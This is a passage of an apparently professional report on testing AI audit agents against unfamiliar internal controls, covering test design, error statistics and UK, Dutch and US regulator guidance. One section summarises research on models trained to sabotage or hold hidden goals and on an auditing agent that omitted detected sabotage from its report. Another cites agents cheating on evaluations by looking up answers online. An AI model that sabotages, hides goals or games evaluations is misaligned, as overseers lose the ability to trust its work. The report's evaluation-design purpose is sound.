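| Barrier to unapproved changes | The release system rejects them | The repository blocks them |
| Way round the barrier | A release manager marks the ticket "emergency" | An administrator bypasses the block |
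| Record of its use | Emergency register, available on request | Bypass log, available on request |
| Misleading evidence | "Approved" marks on a list of feature ideas | The same marks |

Each folder also holds the policy, a staff list, incident reports and the history of the system's settings. The agent needs the same number of requests to reach the decisive record in either version. An audit plan states that any unreviewed change to the revenue calculation makes the control ineffective, so the right answer doesn't depend on how strict the grader is.

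A script can confirm that the planted defect is present. The *SOX Compliance Testing Guide* from HelpMeTest, a software vendor, has sample code that lists recent deployments and checks whether someone other than the author approved each one. Because the code starts from deployments, it finds changes that have no approval at all.

The builder then changes the facts to make a sound case and an undecidable one.

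| Facts | Correct conclusion | Evidence the workpaper must cite |
|---|---|---|
| All six changes were emergencies, with reviews the next day | Effective | Six incident reports and six later reviews |
| Four of the six were routine and never reviewed | Not effective | The four changes, with no incident report or later review |
| The company's index lists incident reports and later reviews for the six, but the folder lacks them | None yet | The missing records, by name |

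Testing each of the two mechanisms with three sets of facts gives six cases. The sound cases are included so that an agent can't do well by distrusting everything unfamiliar, and the undecidable ones so that it can't do well by always guessing.

An agent that never requests the bypass log will still sometimes find the defect by luck, because a random sample of 25 changes includes at least one of the four unreviewed ones about 8% of the time. The firm should therefore run each case several times and check whether the agent requested the log.

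Other pairs can change the vocabulary, the tools or the local rules. The company might call a review a "second look", or its ticket system might return only 100 records at a time. Under a local rule, "approved" might mean that the idea was approved and "ready" that the code was, with the four bad changes marked "approved" but never "ready". A pair that changes only the company's name and product shows how much scores vary when nothing relevant has changed.

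### Separating unfamiliarity from difficulty

Even two carefully matched versions of a test may differ in difficulty, because bypass logs could be harder to read than emergency registers. To check, the firm can have auditors who know both systems work through both versions, then compare their times and errors. But the versions may still differ in difficulty for a model even if people find them equally hard.

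A stronger check uses two copies of the agent. One gets worked examples of ticket controls, and the other gets the same number of examples of repository controls. Suppose they score as follows.

| | Ticket cases | Repository cases |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with ticket examples | 90% | 70% |
| Copy with repository examples | 75% | 85% |

The first copy scores 20 points higher on the kind of case it was trained on, and the second scores 10 points higher. If unfamiliarity lowers a score by u points and the greater difficulty of repository cases lowers it by h points, then u + h = 20 and u − h = 10. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for 15 points of the first copy's gap and difficulty for 5.

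The calculation assumes that the two effects add together and that both sets of examples are equally useful. Both copies also share the same pretraining, so the result measures only the unfamiliarity that the firm can fix with its own examples.

### Four scores instead of one

A single accuracy figure would mix errors with very different costs. The firm should report four results, separately for familiar and unfamiliar cases:

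- **False passes:** the share of defective controls that the agent passes.
- **False exceptions:** the share of sound controls that it reports as failing.
- **Correct abstentions:** the share of undecidable cases in which it declines to conclude and names the missing record. The share of decidable cases in which it abstains belongs beside this figure.
- **Evidence quality:** the share of workpapers that cite the record which settles the question.

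Separate pass rates for defective and sound controls also let the firm adjust for how common defects are. Suppose an agent passes 20% of defective controls and 90% of sound ones. If half the controls in the test are defective, 18% of the agent's passes are wrong. At a client where only 5% of controls are defective, about 1.2% of its passes are wrong (0.01/0.865). The firm needs the second figure to decide whether a pass can go without review, but a test with many planted defects doesn't give that figure directly.

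### Agents that look for planted flaws in AI models

AI safety researchers have tested auditing agents on planted defects, though these agents examine other language models instead of companies. The researchers train a model to misbehave, then measure whether an agent can discover how. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three such agents. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, across 56 models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues mixed three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two sound ones and did not tell the human auditor which were which.

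| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, investigator | Find one model's hidden goal | 13% of attempts, or 42% when many runs pooled their findings |
| Anthropic, evaluation builder | Write a test that separates models with a behaviour from models without it | Worked in 88% of runs |
| Anthropic, broad search | Find ten planted behaviours | Found seven |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Find each model's behaviour | 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |
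| Treutlein and colleagues | Identify the saboteurs | Agent alone flagged one of three; a person using its output classified all five models correctly |

The agents did not know which flaw to expect, but the flaws were not new to the agents' designers, so these tests do not show how the agents would handle unfamiliar controls. Anthropic acknowledges developing its investigator on the same hidden-goal model it used for the test. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for developing tools, yet their published results include behaviours from that group. In the sabotage test, the agent's standard scorecard already included unprompted sabotage of Anthropic. None of these studies compared an agent's performance on kinds of flaw its designers had prepared for with its performance on kinds they had not.

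The studies are still useful for designing an audit test. Anthropic's investigator tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, and an audit agent could come to assume in the same way that nobody can bypass a review. Pooling findings from many separate runs helped.

AuditBench also resembles a set of matched pairs, because each behaviour appears in models trained in different ways. With the best tool, the agent found the behaviour about 85% of the time in models that had learned it from written descriptions. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so its rate for models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations was only about 31%. Testing only the first kind of model would have greatly overstated the agent's ability. The match is imperfect, since the training method may also affect how strongly a model shows the behaviour.

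Treutlein and colleagues found that their agent had usually noticed the sabotage in individual conversations but left it out of its overall report on two of the three saboteurs. An audit agent could similarly record an unexplained bypass on one line of a workpaper and still pass the control. A test should therefore score the evidence and the conclusion separately.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help the agent that used them. A firm that buys a detector for unfamiliar controls should therefore test the detector and the agent together.

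### Checking the test itself

Errors in a test can look like errors by the agent. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The inspecting agent reported major faults in 25.7% of all the tasks and in 38.4% of those on professional work. These figures are only estimates, because the inspecting agent makes mistakes too. In one benchmark, it found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed independently. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a popular coding benchmark are broken.

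Many faults in test tasks come from parts that don't match. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose instructions asked for drugs in a chemical notation, while the grading program looked for their ordinary names. Human reviewers had missed the mismatch. Five AI models checked 50 tasks for under $15 in total, so an audit firm can afford to have AI models check its test cases before its auditors review them.

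Each test case must also contain the defect it is meant to contain. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, requiring each to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. For an audit case, two auditors who haven't been told the defect should be able to establish it from the case folder.

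Simulated systems need their own check. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, describe a medical benchmark whose software reports that it has updated a patient's record when it has changed nothing. If a simulated repository failed to log bypasses, no agent could find the defect, so the builder should perform a bypass and check that the log records it. Bellibatlu and colleagues' automatic checker missed most of the faults they had inserted. In 29 of 33 misses, it had a rule covering the fault but never tried an action that would reveal it.

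### Keeping the answers out of reach

A test measures little if the model has seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends replacing a widely used benchmark for this reason. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that one agent stated a coding test's hidden requirements in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. The newer agent kept following those requirements even after researchers changed the task to contradict them.

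The firm can reduce the risk that the model has already seen the test cases by writing them after its training cutoff, keeping them off the web and getting the supplier to agree not to train on them. Public examples such as RecPlast are poor choices. The firm can also check for memorization by comparing the agent's answers on the sound and defective versions of each case. These look almost the same but have opposite answers, so an agent that remembers one version will tend to repeat its conclusion on the other.

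Agents can also find answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched old test records and found agents that had looked up solutions online or installed newer code that contained the fix. This happened in at least 0.3% of runs on one benchmark and 0.1% on another. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends limiting internet access, removing files and version histories that reveal the answer, adding scoring checks the agent doesn't know about, and reading the records of its runs. In the repository case, even a folder named "defective_v2" would reveal the answer.

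### What invented companies leave out

Invented companies avoid the confidentiality problem, but their records are tidier than those of real companies. Huang and colleagues say that future versions of FinancialAuditBench should include incomplete, inconsistent and badly organised records, and weeks of requests to different people. Without confidential files for comparison, even their auditors could not always tell whether a detail was realistic, such as the share of raw material a factory wastes.

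The defects are also artificial, since designers can plant only the failures they imagine. A real control may work for seven months, change when its owner leaves, and have three conflicting descriptions. The firm can add old audits in which people later discovered that a control had failed, but these include only failures that somebody eventually found. Running the agent alongside human auditors at several new clients, without relying on its conclusions, would cover some of what both sources miss.

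### How many cases are enough?

Suppose an agent makes no false passes on *n* independent defective controls. If its true false-pass rate were *p*, it would have a clean record with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 59 cases and no failures, *p* is just under 5%. Getting below 2% takes 149 cases without a failure, and below 1% takes 299. If the agent fails once, the number needed to stay below 5% rises to 93. These figures apply to each score separately, so testing 59 sound controls doesn't measure how often the agent passes faulty ones. The human auditor in the sabotage test raised no false alarms about two sound models, but with only two cases, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

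The formula also assumes independent cases, and controls at one client are not independent. They share systems, staff and vocabulary, so an agent that misreads one may misread many. If each client supplies *m* controls and the correlation between results at the same client is ρ, then *n* controls are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 controls from ten clients, with ρ = 0.2, that is 1,000/20.8, or about 48. Adding more controls from the same ten clients could never raise the figure above 50. Taking 20 controls from each of 50 clients would raise it to about 208 for the same total.

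Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Repeated runs do not count as new cases either. The coding experiment in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each task 13 times. The denominator in the formula above ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so at worst 13 runs gave little more information than one. Miller recommends averaging the runs on each case and treating that average as one observation.

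For some decisions, the client is the right unit. A firm may want to know how often it will meet a client where the agent passes at least one seriously defective control. If that happened at none of ten test clients, the rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

The firm would need 59 clients to bring the limit below 5%. These limits hold only if the test clients are a random draw from the clients the agent will be used on. Ten clients that volunteered because their records were in good order are not a random draw.

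Matched pairs need fewer cases to detect a difference, because the two versions share much of their difficulty. Suppose a firm tests 60 independent pairs. The agent gets both versions right in 38, only the familiar one in 12, only the unfamiliar one in 2, and neither in 8. Its accuracy is 83% on familiar cases and 67% on unfamiliar ones, a gap of about 17 points. Score each pair 1, 0 or −1 for the difference between the two results, *d*. The standard error of the average is then

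√(Var(d)/60) ≈ 0.059,

which gives a 95% range of about 5 to 28 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen the range to about 1 to 32 points.

A firm that tests an agent across many clients, control families and runs can fit a statistical model to estimate how much each contributes to the variation in scores. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also use such models to estimate the difficulty of individual test items.

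### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and kinds of client. If part of that combination changes, how much of the test to repeat depends on which part changed.

| Change | What to run |
|---|---|
| New model, instructions or reasoning effort | All the cases, plus some fresh ones |
| New or altered tool | A check of the tool, every case that uses it, and a random sample of the rest |
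| New type of client | New matched pairs for whatever is unfamiliar there |
| No known change | A short fixed set, on a schedule |

After a model update, the firm should compare the old and new versions case by case. Even if errors fall from ten to seven in 60 cases, four of those seven may be false passes on controls that the old version judged correctly, and someone should read them before the update goes live. The test should include fresh cases because the new model may have learned the old ones. The firm should run the same comparison after a change in reasoning effort, because a score holds only for the setting at which the firm measured it.

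The random sample is there because the agent may choose a new tool over a better source, even in cases that don't seem to need the tool.

When a firm takes on a new type of client, its earlier test results remain valid for the types it has already tested. The firm can compare the new client with its existing test cases on the five kinds of novelty (records, tools, mechanisms, local meaning and control objectives) and write new pairs only where they differ. For example, a bank that handles software changes through ordinary tickets may need no new cases for that control, but several for its trading limits.

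The scheduled set is meant to detect changes that a supplier makes without notice. It should contain at least 59 independent cases that the present agent passes every time. If an update raised the error rate on such cases to 5%, the agent would fail at least one case in the set about 95% of the time, and the firm could then run the full test.

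## What do audit regulators require when an AI tool goes beyond its tested conditions?

Audit regulators in the UK, the Netherlands and the United States appear to have no specific rule for an AI agent that encounters a control unlike those its firm tested it on. General duties still apply, so the firm must make sure its tools suit the work, and the auditor must gather enough evidence for each conclusion. The British and Dutch regulators have published non-binding guidance on meeting these duties when using AI.

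### Three risks and four safeguards

The most detailed guidance is *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK. It is aimed at the teams that build AI tools inside audit firms and covers three risks to audit quality: the tool's output may be deficient, an auditor may misuse a sound output, or the firm's methodology may allow uses of the tool that don't meet auditing standards.

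An unfamiliar control could lead to any of these. The FRC warns that the model directing an agent may design a work programme that can't achieve its goal, as would happen if an agent looked for tickets at a company that has none. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* illustrates misuse with an auditor who relies on plausible output from a tool designed for a different task. The methodology would be at fault if, for example, a firm's manual accepted the agent's pass as a full test of any control over software changes when the firm had tested the agent only on tickets.

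In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to compare each control with set criteria and combine the results, but doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. The tool may then overstate how well the controls work as a whole. An administrator account that can bypass several controls would be a shared weakness.

The FRC sorts the safeguards into four groups. The table lists those most relevant to unfamiliar controls. "Certification" means the process by which a firm approves a tool before audit teams use it.

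| Group | Relevant suggestions |
|---|---|
| System design and development | Set rules for when the tool must escalate or stop safely, and let it revisit earlier steps when it finds something unexpected |
| Certification | Test ordinary cases, edge cases, a diverse range of cases and known weaknesses |
| Staff education and governance | Tell staff which conditions a client must meet before they use the tool |
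| Human review and oversight | Choose reviewers with the right expertise, who compare the output with what they know of the client |

Firms can rely more on one of these safeguards and less on another. For example, the FRC accepts that a tool with consistently good test results may need less human review. This is reasonable where the test results apply. But if a firm reduces its review because the agent did well in tests on tickets, a client that doesn't use tickets also gets less review, even though those tests don't show that the agent is reliable for that client.

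The FRC also accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from a tool if using it still lowers the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion. This could make sense at the software company, where a random sample of 25 changes would usually miss all four that nobody reviewed. An agent that examined every change and recognised the problem half the time would do much better. But the firm would need to know that the agent's detection rate was one half at this company, and it usually doesn't know the rate at an unfamiliar client.

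### Is a new client a new use case?

Under the FRC's approach, a firm certifies a tool for a particular use case, and may recertify it before using it on "a materially different use case". The firm decides how broadly to define each use case. The company without tickets falls within "testing the approval of software changes", so nothing prompts a new test if the firm certifies its agent for that, but it falls outside a narrower definition such as "testing approvals recorded in tickets".

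The FRC notes that broad definitions lead to fewer certifications, though each may take more work. For controls, that work would include testing several mechanisms that serve the same objective. The FRC also lists narrow testing as one reason a firm might restrict when staff use a tool.

The guidance gives a longer example of how these safeguards work together, in which a hypothetical firm has a tool that reads a client's contracts and flags those where a misstatement of revenue is more likely, so that auditors can test them. The firm tries the tool on contracts from different sectors, with different terminology, and on some deliberately ambiguous ones. It sets criteria that the client and its contracts must meet, and the auditor records on the audit file how well the client meets them. If the tool can't determine with confidence how to treat a passage, it refers the passage to a person.

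By default, nobody checks the tool's rating of each contract. The FRC reasons that the tool's performance in testing is therefore "a good proxy" for its performance in use. That holds only if the client's contracts resemble the test contracts, so the firm's criteria need to identify differences that could affect the tool's performance. Under a criterion such as "the client approves changes before release", the software company would qualify without further review.

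The request for help is a limited safeguard because it relies on the model detecting its own uncertainty, and agents often carry on when they should stop. If the tool confidently rates a risky contract as low risk, the contract is left out of the sample. The FRC's hypothetical firm tells its auditors to watch for signs of such errors while they test the other contracts.

The FRC's other example, a tool that summarises board minutes, is safer but saves less time. The auditor still has to read the minutes, so they can notice what the summary left out. The hypothetical firm considered a more complex tool that might have allowed a lighter review, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough.

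### Duties and advice in the UK

The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as a record of good practice, not a response to failures the regulator had found. The law firm RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI* calls the guidance "non-prescriptive", so a firm does not break a rule by ignoring one of its suggestions.

The auditing and quality standards set the binding duties. ISQM (UK) 1 requires a firm to run a system of quality management, which includes obtaining or developing suitable technology, maintaining it and using it appropriately. ISA (UK) 220 makes the engagement partner, who leads the audit, responsible for its quality. ISA (UK) 230 covers documentation, and the FRC's *AI in Audit*, published in June 2025, confirms that this standard applies to automated tools that use AI.

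Using an agent outside its tested range is not a breach in itself, but it could become one if the firm had no good reason to think the agent suited the work, or if the auditor relied on the agent's conclusion without enough evidence.

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), released alongside that documentation guidance (FRC, 2025), examined how the six largest UK audit firms certify technology. It found that all six tested their tools before approving them, but only two recorded a tool's limitations in the certification template. The others said they would pass on such information through training and guidance where relevant.

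Most of the firms recertified a tool only when the tool itself changed, and they generally relied on its owner to notice the change. One also required recertification at least every three years. An unusual client would not trigger recertification under either rule, because the tool is the same as before. Some firms ran their pilots on lower-risk audits, which limits the harm from mistakes but may reveal little about harder cases. None formally measured how its tools affected audit quality.

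The firms supplied this information in 2024, when they were still planning changes to their certification processes to cover AI, so their practice may have improved. The FRC does not appear to have published a review of how firms use generative AI since then, and in July 2026 its *AI in Audit* web page listed only guidance and a factsheet. Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, reports that the FRC issued further guidance in November on how firms can stay independent of their clients when they use technology.

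### Building blocks in the Netherlands

The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, looked at 13 audit firms and published its advice in *12 Building blocks for controlled use of auditing tools* (2025), which covers ordinary software as well as AI. The blocks concern risk management, input data, controlled implementation and the use of AI, and the AFM wants firms to have the first three of these in place before they add advanced AI.

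The AFM's advice on input data is the most useful for unfamiliar controls. It expects auditors to resolve doubts about a client's data before they use a tool to obtain evidence from it. In one example, a client's system has many accounts with elevated privileges, and the auditor should find out what changes those accounts made. An auditor who did this at the software company would ask for the bypass log, regardless of the agent's plan. The AFM also describes auditors comparing the row count of an export with that of the source system, which would reveal an incomplete list of changes.

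The AFM recommends that firms control the implementation of tools with a policy that defines when a tool does and doesn't suit an audit objective. It praises firms that try new tools on invented but representative data, or run them alongside traditional procedures. Some firms also send a specialist to help when a team uses a tool for the first time. A firm could also send a specialist when a team experienced with its AI agent first uses it on a new kind of control.

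Three expectations apply only to AI. The firm should control how it deploys the tool, for example by checking its answers against a benchmark after each model update. The tool's results should be verifiable or replicable. The external auditor remains responsible for those results. One firm's tool displays a reliability score and makes the auditor validate each output before moving to the next step.

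Replicability is a weak test for this purpose because an agent can make the same error every time. Links to source documents help more, but only with the evidence the agent collected.

The block on following up results has a similar limit. The AFM criticises auditors for not investigating all the large outliers that their tool flagged when it compared goods movements with bank transactions. Following up every alert would catch many false exceptions, but it would miss false passes because they produce no alert.

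The AFM leaves firms to decide which blocks they need. Some of its advice restates Dutch auditing standards, which are binding. The AFM also plans to pay more attention to audit tools in its reviews. The Dutch and UK standards are based on those of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, so the main duties are much the same in both countries. In the United States, the PCAOB writes its own standards.

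### United States: evidence and quality control

AS 2201, the PCAOB standard that bears most directly on control testing, requires evidence that each control the auditor selects is effective, whether a person or an AI agent tests it. If an agent concludes that a control is effective but the firm never tested the agent on that kind of control, the agent's conclusion is weak evidence by itself. The records it collected may still be good evidence if a person checks that they are complete and reaches a separate conclusion.

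The PCAOB has updated its standards on audit evidence (AS 1105) and on responding to risk (AS 2301). The changes apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. According to the PCAOB, they should make it less likely that auditors who analyse data with technology will issue a report without enough evidence. But according to the Federal Register notice (2024), the changes do not address matters specific to AI, or how a firm decides whether a tool is appropriate.

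One new paragraph covers electronic information that a client received from someone else, such as a customer's order. The PCAOB (2025) explains in staff guidance that the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the client handled it, then test either the information or the controls over it. The paragraph doesn't specify how much testing is enough. An agent that accepts the client's file without taking these steps would not meet the requirement.

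Deciding whether a tool suits the work is part of a firm's quality control, which a new standard, QC 1000, will govern from December 15, 2026. The PCAOB postponed the standard by a year (PCAOB, 2025) and amended it in September 2026 (PCAOB, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the amendments on November 2 (Bramwell, 2026), and the effective date did not change (Prickett, 2026). Older interim standards apply until December 15 (Mondaq, *PCAOB delays implementation of QC 1000 until December 2026*).

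According to Deloitte's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of Quality Control Standard* (2025), QC 1000 requires firms to identify their own risks and adopt policies to guard against them. For a firm that uses agents widely, unfamiliar controls are arguably one of those risks.

Under one of the September amendments, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit has to look for similar ones in other audits only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. Relying on an unsupported pass would probably qualify, so if the agent missed the bypass log at one company, the firm would have to look for the same error elsewhere. That search makes sense because the same agent with the same plan has probably repeated the error at every client with a similar repository.

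CalCPA, a professional body for accountants in California, says US firms have no formal safe harbour for using AI, meaning no set steps that would protect them if a regulator objected. Firms assume that existing standards allow AI as long as they validate their tools properly. Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member, said in November 2025 that the board had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed clear guidance on validating AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025) reports that the PCAOB's own technology working group had asked for guidance and field tests in a May 2024 report, which the board released 16 months later.

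### Who answers for a wrong conclusion?

The FRC holds firms and the individuals who sign audit reports accountable however they use AI, and the AFM takes the same view, so a partner can't use the firm's certification of the agent as a defence.

But the partner may lack the information needed to meet that responsibility. In the FRC's study, firms kept certification records centrally rather than on each audit file, and most left a tool's limits out of the certification template. The AFM found that it was not always clear where in an audit a team had used AI. A partner could therefore approve the agent's work on a bypassed control without knowing that the firm had tested the agent only on tickets, or even that an agent had done the work.

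The rules also leave three practical questions to firms.

| Question | FRC guidance | AFM building blocks | PCAOB standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is an unfamiliar control environment? | Not defined; the firm defines each use case | Not defined; the firm's policy sets conditions for use | Not defined |
| How many errors are too many? | A matter of professional judgement | No limit, though the AFM suggests tracking measures such as precision and recall | No limit for tools; the auditor needs sufficient evidence |
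| Must the agent ever abstain? | No, but the contract tool escalates when unsure | No, but one praised tool makes the auditor validate its output | No; the duties fall on the auditor |

There are good reasons not to set a single error limit. A false pass usually does more harm than a false exception, and an acceptable error rate for a tool that suggests questions would be far too high for one that tests controls without review. But with no limit at all, two firms can approve agents with very different error rates, and readers of their audit reports can't tell. Requiring firms to record the range of cases they tested, with the error rate for each, would give partners and inspectors records to check without setting one limit for every tool.

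### Practitioners' objections

ICAEW, a body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, collected reactions from the profession in *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026). Daniel Clark, who chairs its Technology Faculty Board, was disappointed that the guidance gave only one paragraph to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output. The FRC mentions it in several other places, but Clark is right that the treatment is thin. Automation bias matters most for unfamiliar controls, where a tidy workpaper may be all the reviewer can rely on.

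Clark also wanted more guidance on suppliers, because most AI now used in audits is a feature of an existing product. A firm that buys such a feature may not know which kinds of control the supplier tested it on. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, said the guidance assumes teams of specialists that smaller firms don't have. Accountancy Europe's *Generative AI in audit and assurance* (2026) has since offered small firms practical advice on uses and risks.

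The FRC has not answered these points directly, but Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM, who sat on the working group that contributed to the guidance, responded to some of them. He acknowledged that some readers had found the guidance dense, and advised auditors to start with the two worked examples. He also said that no firm can guarantee the right output every time, because the possible inputs are too varied, and that the FRC could still publish more for other parts of the market. According to RPC, the FRC also plans an "Audit Tech and AI Sandbox", where firms can test real uses of AI with the regulator's input.

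## What should an auditor do when an agent meets an unfamiliar control?

Suppose an agent at the software company without tickets has sampled 25 changes to the billing program and drafted 25 exceptions. Ordinary software can catch a jump that large in the exception rate, so the auditor in charge gets an alert. A sensible order of work is then:

1. Suspend reliance on the agent's conclusion.
2. Identify the kind of novelty.
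3. Walk through the control with the people who operate it, and judge its design.
4. Rewrite the test criteria.
5. Obtain the evidence from its source.
6. Reperform a sample by hand.
7. Decide whether the agent may resume.

These steps are ordinary audit practice, but no published trial appears to have tested the sequence with AI agents. The order matters because each step determines what the auditor looks for in the next. An auditor who skips to the fifth step will ask for approval tickets, as the agent did, and learn only that the company has none.

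### One real exception among 25

To suspend reliance, the auditor saves the draft as it stands, without accepting or deleting the 25 exceptions. The auditor also pauses any work that depends on the draft, such as a revenue test whose size depends on whether the company controls changes to its billing program.

The auditor then opens a few of the exceptions and finds that each was flagged because it had no ticket. How much of the test needs rebuilding depends on what is new about the control.

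| What is new | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|
| Records or formats | Match the fields to the existing criteria and rerun the test |
| Tools | Check that the agent retrieved every record, then rerun the test |
| Mechanism | Keep the control objective and write new criteria |
| Local meaning of evidence | Ask what the term means here, and check the answer against real cases |
| Control objective | Start from what could go wrong, with a specialist's help |

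Here both the records and the mechanism are new, so the auditor traces one ordinary change with a developer, from the first edit to its release. The auditor also traces an emergency change, and asks who can bypass the block and who can edit the repository's settings. Three administrators can do both. Company policy allows a bypass only in an emergency, with an incident report and a review by two colleagues by the end of the next working day. The auditor judges this design adequate, but notes that software enforces only the ordinary route, so after a bypass the control depends on people remembering to do the review.

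Under the new criteria, a change passes if two people other than its author reviewed the released version of the code beforehand. It also passes if an administrator bypassed the block in a documented emergency and two colleagues reviewed the change in time. The settings must also have required two reviews all year.

The auditor takes the list of 1,200 changes from the live system's release log, because the repository's list of reviewed changes would omit any that skipped review. The repository has review records for 1,194 changes, and the bypass log lists the other six. If the totals had not matched, some changes would have gone live by a third route. The settings history shows that the rule required two reviews throughout the year. In a test copy of the repository, a developer tries to release a change with one review, and the software blocks it. One attempt is enough because the software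 applies the rule the same way as long as the settings don't change.

Finally, the auditor reperforms the test on the agent's 25 changes, checking the reviewers' accounts against the staff list in case one person has two. Twenty-four changes have two proper reviews. The other, which altered how the program spreads annual subscriptions across months, has none. It is a real exception because an administrator bypassed the block to release it before the month-end accounts, without an incident report or a later review.

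In the bypass log, the auditor finds three more such bypasses outside the sample, along with two genuine emergencies that colleagues reviewed the next morning. The control therefore did not operate effectively. The agent's draft reached the same conclusion for the wrong reason, and a company that acted on it would have introduced tickets and left the bypass unchanged.

### Why dismissing the alerts would have missed it

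An auditor who checks a few of the 25 alerts and dismisses the rest will probably miss the real exception. This is a natural response, because all the alerts list the same reason and the company can quickly show that it is wrong. If the auditor checks three at random, the chance of missing the exception is 22/25, or 88%. With ten checks, it is still 60%.

False alarms may also make auditors less willing to investigate, and 24 of the 25 alerts at the software company are false. *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which practising auditors showed low scepticism towards red flags when the tool's false-positive rate was high. Consistent rewards for scepticism helped in general, but not when that rate was high.

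Checking all 25 would not have been enough either, because a random sample of that size usually contains none of the four unreviewed changes. Every alert is then false and dismissing them all is correct, but the four changes are still in the billing program. The alerts were useful because they showed that the test did not suit the company. The bypass log reveals the failure, so the auditor needs it whether or not any alert is real.

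### When the evidence is missing

Four changes out of 1,200 is a rate of 0.3%, but all four altered the revenue calculation, so the rate is a poor measure of the risk. The auditor can recalculate a sample of bills issued after each change. Correct bills would give some assurance about the accounts but would not remove the deficiency. Under the PCAOB's standard, a deficiency's severity depends on what misstatement it could allow, whether or not one has occurred.

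Suppose instead that the company had kept its bypass log for only 90 days. The auditor could still find the six changes by comparing the release log with the review records, because any change released without reviews must have bypassed the block. The reasons for the bypasses would be harder to recover. If the policy required an incident report and nobody wrote one, the missing report is an exception. If someone wrote a report and the company later deleted it, the auditor does not know whether the control worked, and should record that uncertainty instead of a pass or a fail.

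The auditor's next step depends on the purpose of the audit. In an audit of the accounts, the auditor can stop relying on the control and test revenue directly by checking more invoices and recalculating more amounts. In an audit of internal control, checking more invoices can't replace evidence about the control. Another control might cover the same risk, such as finance staff comparing billed amounts with signed contracts each month. If none does, the auditor has to consider how the gap affects the opinion. If a restriction on the work remains, the auditor should, under the PCAOB's standard, either withdraw or disclaim an opinion, which means stating that the auditor can't give one.

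### Conclusions the agent has already reached

By the time of the alert, the agent may have drafted conclusions on 60 other controls at the company. The auditor can sort these by how the error affects each one. If five of the tests also looked for tickets, for example to show who approved new user accounts, those five need new criteria and a full retest.

Another 12 conclusions concern automated checks inside the billing program, such as one that compares each invoice with the price list. The agent tested each check once, assuming that nobody could change the program without review. Four changes were made without review, so the auditor has to find out which checks they might have affected and retest those.

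The remaining 43 have no obvious link to the error. The auditor might reperform 15 of them, starting with passes, because the company will dispute false exceptions without being asked. If four of the 43 were wrong and the auditor chose the 15 at random, the sample would miss all four about 17% of the time. Finding no errors is therefore only moderately reassuring, and a single error of the same kind would justify redoing the rest.

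Sorting conclusions this way requires a record of what each one relied on. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the problem for trading agents, which store beliefs in memory and reuse them. In their example, an agent reads an altered headline on the first day, records a favourable view of a company and buys its shares on the third and fifth days. They list as an unsolved problem how to find every later decision that a bad input affected.

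An audit agent's stored note that "this company has no control over software changes" could affect later tests in the same way. The auditor needs to delete the note before the agent resumes and look for conclusions based on it. If the records don't show which conclusions those are, it is safer to treat every conclusion drafted after the note as suspect.

### Does human review work?

This procedure depends on a person noticing what the agent missed, which automation bias makes less likely. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the tool did not flag. At the software company, reporting all 25 exceptions would be an error of commission, and never asking for the bypass log would be an error of omission.

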